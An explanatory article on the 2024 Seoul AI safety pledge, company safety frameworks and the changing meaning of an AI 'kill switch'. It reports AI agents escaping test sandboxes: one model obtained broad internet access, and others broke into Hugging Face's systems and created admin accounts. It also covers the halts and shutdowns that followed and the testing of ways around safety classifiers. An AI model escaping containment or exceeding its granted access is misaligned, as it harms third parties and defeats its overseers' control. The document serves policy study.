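# Tech industry AI safety commitments and the "kill switch" for worst-case scenarios

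## The 2024 Seoul pledge and the origin of the "kill switch" label

A kill switch on a machine cuts the power in an emergency. In discussions of artificial intelligence, people use the phrase more loosely to mean a company's promise not to build or release a dangerous AI model, the withdrawal of a model that customers already use, or the rapid stopping of a system that is doing damage. Much of the confusion goes back to 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting on AI safety that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen technology companies signed a voluntary pledge there, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments for short). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The companies promised that, as a last resort, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not control its severe risks,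 and journalists called this promise a kill switch.

### The headlines

The headline of Sloan (2024), *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, in the business magazine Fortune, also mentioned "Terminator-style risks". The article was more measured, describing a policy under which companies "would halt development of their most advanced AI models" if the models passed certain risk thresholds. It also noted that the agreement had no legal force and defined no thresholds. The Associated Press story *AI companies pledge to develop tech safely at AI summit* (2024), which SecurityWeek ran as *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*, described companies "pulling the plug" on their systems. It said companies facing intolerable risks would have to "hit the kill switch and stop developing or deploying their models and systems". A day later, a headline on the Indian site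 Firstpost said Google, OpenAI and others would "add a 'kill switch' to AI", which suggests a component built into the systems. But the article, *AI Seoul Summit* (Das, 2024), also described a policy of halting development.

Other outlets did not use the phrase "kill switch". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported "voluntary safety commitments", and ITPro asked in the headline of *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* whether the companies would stick to their promise. The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, does not use the phrase either. Its closest wording comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the companies' commitment "to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe, and added that regulation would have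 to follow.

### What the companies signed

The pledge, which the policy archive AGORA keeps in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". In the preamble, each company commits to publishing a safety framework describing how it will handle severe risks. The frameworks were due before the next summit, planned for February 2025 in France.

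Outcome 1 covers risk management and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Under paragraph I, companies assess each model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, check whether a model has crossed them, and monitor how close it is. They are to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Paragraph III covers ways to keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing how a system behaves or protecting unreleased models from theft.

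The headlines come from paragraph IV. In it, companies commit to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk under the threshold. In paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

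Outcome 2, on accountability, consists of paragraph VI, under which companies assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. Under Outcome 3, on openness, companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the pledge (VII) and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in judging their risks (VIII). Paragraph VII exempts information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. On the day of the pledge, Computer Weekly described this exception as a limit on the promised transparency. Companies are still supposed to share more detail with governments and other trusted bodies.

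These paragraphs do not describe a device or use the words "switch", "shutdown" or "halt". They also do not require companies to be able to stop a running system within a given time. Whether the pledge covers a model already on the market is open to interpretation. Companies assess risk throughout a model's life and must have a process for a model that crosses a threshold, so a generous reader could infer a duty to withdraw it, though the text never states one.

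The companies make the judgement at every step. If a company draws its line at a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company writes the test, runs it, reads the results, and decides whether its filters bring the danger back under the line. Governments may have a say in where the line goes, "as appropriate". *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, likewise says that each company would outline the thresholds at which risks "would be deemed by it" to be intolerable. A company may also change its approach later if it announces the change and gives reasons. Companies have to run checks during training only when they find them appropriate, so the promise not to develop a model can depend on a test that nobody has to run before the model is finished.

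The clause still has some force, because outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it has published. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the official announcement that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But no regulator checks compliance with the pledge, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

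A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for example by deception or self-replication. In the same release, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' commitment as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her description is narrower than paragraph IV, in which the companies also promised not to develop such models.

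### Who signed, and what was new

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the others as Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, the British government added four names, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had not signed, so the voluntary pledge did not apply to them.

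In 2023, before the Seoul pledge, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which they intended to keep until regulation covering the same issues took effect. The companies at Seoul repeated most of these commitments in their preamble as "current best practices": red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), information sharing, protection against theft, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and labels for AI-generated content. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 governments present signed a non-binding declaration on cooperation, and several developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

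Companies had already promised to test and report. The Seoul pledge added that a developer must hold a model back if its risk reaches a certain level, and it set a date by which each company had to state that level in writing. It also brought in Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms.

### What there is to switch off

Whether any of this can work as an emergency stop depends on what an AI model physically is. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, which can take months on thousands of specialised chips, a developer's software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. Developers save versions along the way, called checkpoints. The stored weights are ordinary files, which do nothing on their own but are easy to copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

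Running an AI model is called inference. Chips load the model's weights and calculate an output from the user's input. A popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several data centres, so switching it off means ending many separate processes. The weight files remain afterwards, and an operator can use them to start the model again.

Most leading developers sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) to computers that the developer or a cloud provider operates. This hosted access lets the developer refuse a request, block an account or close the whole service. Developers of open-weight models give up that control because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Some of the Seoul signatories release models openly. In the UK government's announcement, Meta's Nick Clegg praised the company's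 newly released Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute affirmed the institute's commitment to open-source language models. If the developer of an open-weight model later decides that the risk is intolerable, it can decline to publish the next version, but it cannot take back the copies already on other people's computers.

An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as executing code, moving money or logging in to other computers. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. This cycle can run for hours without a person stepping in. Ending inference prevents an agent from choosing another step but doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. An account it has opened stays open, and a program it has started on someone else's server keeps running until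 someone finds it.

### Halt, recall and emergency shutdown

A halt is a decision not to train a model, to stop training it, or not to release it. The companies promised this in Seoul, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety frameworks do set conditions for a halt. Anthropic made a partial halt in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company did not plan to make the model generally available and offered it only to selected organisations through a security programme, Project Glasswing. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that when a researcher urged an early version to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing, it went beyond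 the request and obtained broad internet access.

A recall is the withdrawal of a model that is already in use. Two months later, Anthropic recalled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government directive. The directive, issued under export-control law, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable them for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who had a script sending requests to Fable 5 that evening, recorded the end of access at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that the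 model returned worldwide on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the government worried that a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had accused either model of acting on its own. Closing hosted access was enough to address the government's worry, so the weights did not have to be removed.

An emergency shutdown rapidly stops a running system that is causing serious harm or is about to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it stopped the tests on 20 July, and its staff began removing administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the responsible family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July,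 OpenAI ended all training and inference connected with the main model involved. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that staff had missed. The main model was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, so no customer lost access to anything, and neither a decision against release nor a recall would have helped.

By that summer, popular use of "kill switch" had moved towards this last meaning. On 23 July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to keep a working ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Fortune had reported in a 2024 headline that tech companies "have agreed to" a kill switch, while Roll Call's 2026 headline was *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.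 Both headlines can be right only because the phrase changed meaning between them. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu stated that developers were not required to maintain a working ability to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the improvised use of export law against Anthropic's models as the two problems the bill was meant to solve.

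Lieu also gave a reason for the change of emphasis, saying "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." For a model that only answers questions, the main decision is whether to release it. An agent can go wrong long after release, in the middle of a task and on computers its developer does not own. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would issue an order and the company would have to carry it out on its own machines. There would be no single button in a government building, and the switch in the 2024 headlines was not a physical object either.

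## How company safety frameworks are meant to lead to a halt

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are meant to turn their pledge to halt into a procedure. A company identifies a severe risk, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the company stops training the model or doesn't release it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and by December 2025 it counted twelve developers with such a framework.

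The early steps look similar across companies, but the last one varies widely. Under Anthropic's current framework, no rule forces a halt, even if a model does badly at every earlier step.

### One threshold from start to finish

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth edition since February, took effect on 8 July 2026. Among other risks, it covers help with chemical and biological weapons, for which it sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of one of the world's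 leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to these thresholds. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that Anthropic created to protect its public mission.

The policy does not list the tests. Anthropic used to specify some in advance but stopped in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now choose and run the tests, sometimes with outside help, and write up the results in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis. For models that only its own staff use, the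 reporting duties cover sabotage by the model and automated research. An in-house model that is dangerous only because of the information it can provide about pathogens can therefore stay out of the reports until release.

Next, staff judge the safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security around the weights. It also sets a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for the lower threshold but does not guarantee it.

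Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to find ways around its own classifiers and compared the results with those of outside participants in reward programmes that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The goal was to match or beat everything the outsiders found, and in October Anthropic declared the goal met. This is good evidence that Anthropic can find holes in its classifiers, but weaker evidence about how much a determined novice could do with a hole that everyone missed.

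The chief executive and the RSO then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers may comment publicly, and the trust can ask for such a review, but reviewers cannot block a release.

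Suppose testers find that a new model gives serious help to a biology undergraduate, and that attackers keep getting past the classifiers. Anthropic would have to report this and explain why it thought the benefits justified the risk. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", but no clause obliges it to withhold the model. Under the biological-weapons procedure, two executives make the final judgement. Anthropic's only firm commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply to models that have crossed a different threshold, the one for automating AI research.

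### Seven frameworks compared

Other companies tie the test result to the halt more tightly, at least on paper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI has not replaced this framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which shows how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, calls the older document the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

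Four more companies reissued their frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April. Meta broadened an earlier document into its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI (2026) issued its current edition on 30 June. Amazon still uses its 2025 framework. Entries marked "2025" below give the rule from an edition of that year, which the company may have reworded since. A "safety case" is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough.

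| Company and current edition | What triggers a halt | Training or release | Who decides | What allows an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model can automate AI research, Anthropic lacks a strong safety argument, and it either clearly leads or has only well-protected rivals | Both | Chief executive and RSO; board and trust too if rivals' risks weigh heavily | The duty tied to leading ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
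| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | High: release. Critical: training as well | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal safety group; the board can overrule | A rival has a comparable model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case (2025) | Release, and some large-scale internal use (2025) | An internal governance body (2025) | Google may make its adoption of the rules depend on other developers (2025) |
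| Meta, April 2026 | High or critical risk that safeguards cannot bring down (2025) | High: release. Critical: training (2025) | Senior leaders (2025) | Only dangers that the model would "uniquely" enable count (2025) |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce (2025) | Both (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates (2025) | Assessors may weigh what the model adds to tools already available (2025) |
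| Amazon, 2025 | A critical threshold for weapons, hacking or automated AI research, without adequate safeguards | Release | Senior leadership | For weapons, only help beyond what public tools offer counts |
| xAI, June 2026 | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted weapons questions (2025) | Release; xAI may also shut down a running system (2025) | Staff assigned to each risk (2025) | Expected benefits may outweigh a failed test (2025) |

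Whether a framework covers training or only release matters more now than in 2024. A rule about release alone would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Amazon's framework, which governs release, offers the least protection in either case.

In every row, the company's own people make the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst's assessment, welcomes Google's stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

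Vague standards widen that discretion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision strengthened the requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because "adequate safeguards" could mean that testers failed to break them in a week, or that the company can show attackers would fail almost every time. A model could easily pass the first standard and fail the second.

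### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's exception is the most explicit. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

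Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that explains how to culture a pathogen, a strict filter on ChatGPT sends an attacker elsewhere and mostly inconveniences honest biologists. This argument is reasonable if the two models are substitutes, but a company's new model may be more accurate than the one already available, easier to use or better at correcting a novice's mistakes. The company also judges for itself whether the model it wants to release makes a difference.

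Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten companies release models one after another and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, the total rises by ten points, even though each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is minor compared with the risk that was already there. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its own standards can fall but sets no minimum for the rival's.

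A company can get a similar effect without an exception clause by how it defines the threshold. Amazon counts help with weapons only if it goes beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, and Meta's 2025 framework counted only dangers that its model would "uniquely" enable. Every public release by a competitor makes such a threshold harder to reach. OpenAI avoids this for its High biological threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

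Anthropic takes rivals into account when it decides whether to proceed. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and it goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is also the case that requires approval from the board and the trust. The Seoul commitments contain no such exceptions.

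### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, went further than most of those that followed. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment as saying that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise says that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. After several revisions, Anthropic still presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the change, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

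Even in that edition, the promise to pause had an exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Pausing was still the default, and anyone who wanted to continue had to justify the exception.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and most of the demanding safety standards went into the second group. Of these it now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What remains of the duty to delay applies in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research:

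- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

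The most likely situation lies between these two, with competitors close behind and nobody able to be sure how careful they are. The policy requires no delay in that case. This gap became more pressing in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its research-automation threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic is also considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

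Anthropic's main reason for the February change is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now prefers to require a good argument for safety.

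Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and the same reasoning is the best argument for a fixed rule. A company promises to pause because it expects to have strong commercial reasons to continue when the time comes. If it can relax the rule for those reasons, the rule gives little protection.

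In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It already had that freedom, so outsiders cannot hold it to anything new. In June the company went further and supported a pause on AI development, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not believe it was "a genuine call to slow down". *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

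### Whether a lone pause helps

The collective-action argument is easier to judge with numbers. In a simple example, two companies, A and B, can each pause or continue. Each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's score is listed first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. So A continues whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both continue and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to pause regardless of what B does, B can continue and score 4, leaving A with 1. With these scores, Anthropic is right that a company that pledges alone to pause gives its rival the lead.

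The conclusion depends on the lone racer's score of 4. That score might be lower if a company that races on alone would face all the blame for an accident, or if its managers fear the accident itself. If the score is 2, each company does best by copying the other. Pausing earns 3 rather than 2 if the other company pauses, and racing earns 2 rather than 1 if it does not. Mutual restraint can then last, but only if each company can check that the other has stopped. A conditional pledge makes sense in this version of the game, provided somebody builds the means of checking. Anthropic said in June that a joint pause would need a credible way for laboratories to show they had slowed, though Scientific American found it short on specifics.

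Both versions measure what the companies want. Anthropic's stronger claim, that pausing alone could make everyone less safe, requires a different calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's own models add 2 percentage points. Suppose also that Anthropic's research, example and lobbying lower the total by *d* points, and that all this influence disappears if it pauses. The risk is then (12 − *d*)% if Anthropic continues and 10% if it pauses, so pausing increases the risk only if *d* is greater than 2. If a paused Anthropic kept half its influence, *d* would have to be greater than 4.

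Nobody knows how much Anthropic's safety practices influence other companies, or how much risk its being ahead adds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives reasons to think the influence is large. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which adds risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presses this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example draws others into both the safety race and the race to advance AI, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low to make that worthwhile.

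In the same essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, without asking competitors to do likewise. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise is a poor guide to the cost of the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon. Tech Trenches also notes that outsiders never saw the original start date and cannot check the new one.

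Even so, the delay weakens the collective-action argument in one respect. The argument is strongest against an open-ended pause, which could erase a company's whole lead. A six-week delay limits what a company can lose, and Anthropic chose to delay with no agreement in place. A framework could therefore require a company to delay for a fixed period after a failed safety test, even if the company refuses to promise an indefinite halt.

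Competition still seems to affect how long a company will wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he has set the wait at 14 days for Anthropic alone.

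## Whether companies have kept their pledges

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a survey by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had a finished framework by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft, and took six months to produce the final version it had promised within three. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's December 2025 list of twelve developers that had published a framework. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia are on the list, and MiniMax and 01.ai are not.

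METR may have missed a document or declined to count one. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that two of the six companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), publish a full framework.

The pledge also required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked it item by item. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reports that most signatories had failed to deliver every component, and names Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta did have a framework, so the complaint about Meta must concern the framework's contents. Twelve documents from twenty companies is a modest result for the easiest part of the pledge, since writing one didn't require a company to stop anything.

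### How outsiders score the companies

The most transparent grading concerns an earlier pledge, the voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, counting only what each company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements, each with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

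The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 equally weighted indicators. One covered the White House pledge to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". This wording was too vague to score, so the researchers required a company to identify such a team publicly and to have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection AI passed because they had built trust and safety checks into their launch process and authorised the teams to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored zero on this indicator, which lowered their overall scores by 3.3 percentage points each. OpenAI came first overall with 83.3%, having satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53%.

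A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a powerful safety team that it never writes about gets the same mark as a company with no team. Some high marks are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither passed automatically.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Protecting weights matters for any kill switch because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Secrecy explains some of the zeros, since describing defences in detail would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator was met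 by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more at little risk.

None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company would halt a dangerous model, because the 2023 commitments did not include a promise to do so. The best available source on that question is the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, and four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. Staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each domain against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

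| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | did not sign | F | D | F |
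| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | F | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | F | F |

OpenAI can score 83% in one study and a C in the other because the first rewards disclosure and the second reflects whether experts think the measures are good enough. The second study's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They could not tell which body at Google can halt a model independently of its executives. At xAI they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the threshold has almost no practical effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

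The grades deserve some caution. The institute keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential, so readers cannot check how it arrived at a C+ the way they can check OpenAI's 25 points. Z.ai received a D- for its safety framework without having published one, and the institute says the grade mostly reflects Chinese regulation. The institute's web page gives C- as the top grade for existential safety, but the highest on its scorecard is D+. Two of the seven reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, run advocacy groups. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

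### What companies did on reaching a threshold

Scorecards mostly measure paperwork. A better test of a framework is what its owner does when a model reaches the line.

The first important cases came in 2025 and concerned biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, and it applied the stricter protections its policy required in that case. These included classifiers and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar approach in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High biological capability although it lacked definitive evidence. To their credit, both companies applied safeguards before they were certain of the danger, though they released the products at the same time rather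 than withholding them.

The safeguards were also less effective than Anthropic had believed. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still only to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but it cannot reliably judge its safeguards adequate without knowing whether they are working.

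The second case is the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met. The company's policy defines the threshold as a doubling of pace, with one year bringing as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. According to Zinner, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. Forecasts are allowed because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waited for proof would decide too late.

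Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had accelerated changed quickly. In the spring, the company judged that doubling overall progress would take a productivity boost roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing, according to a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In an August report, it put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

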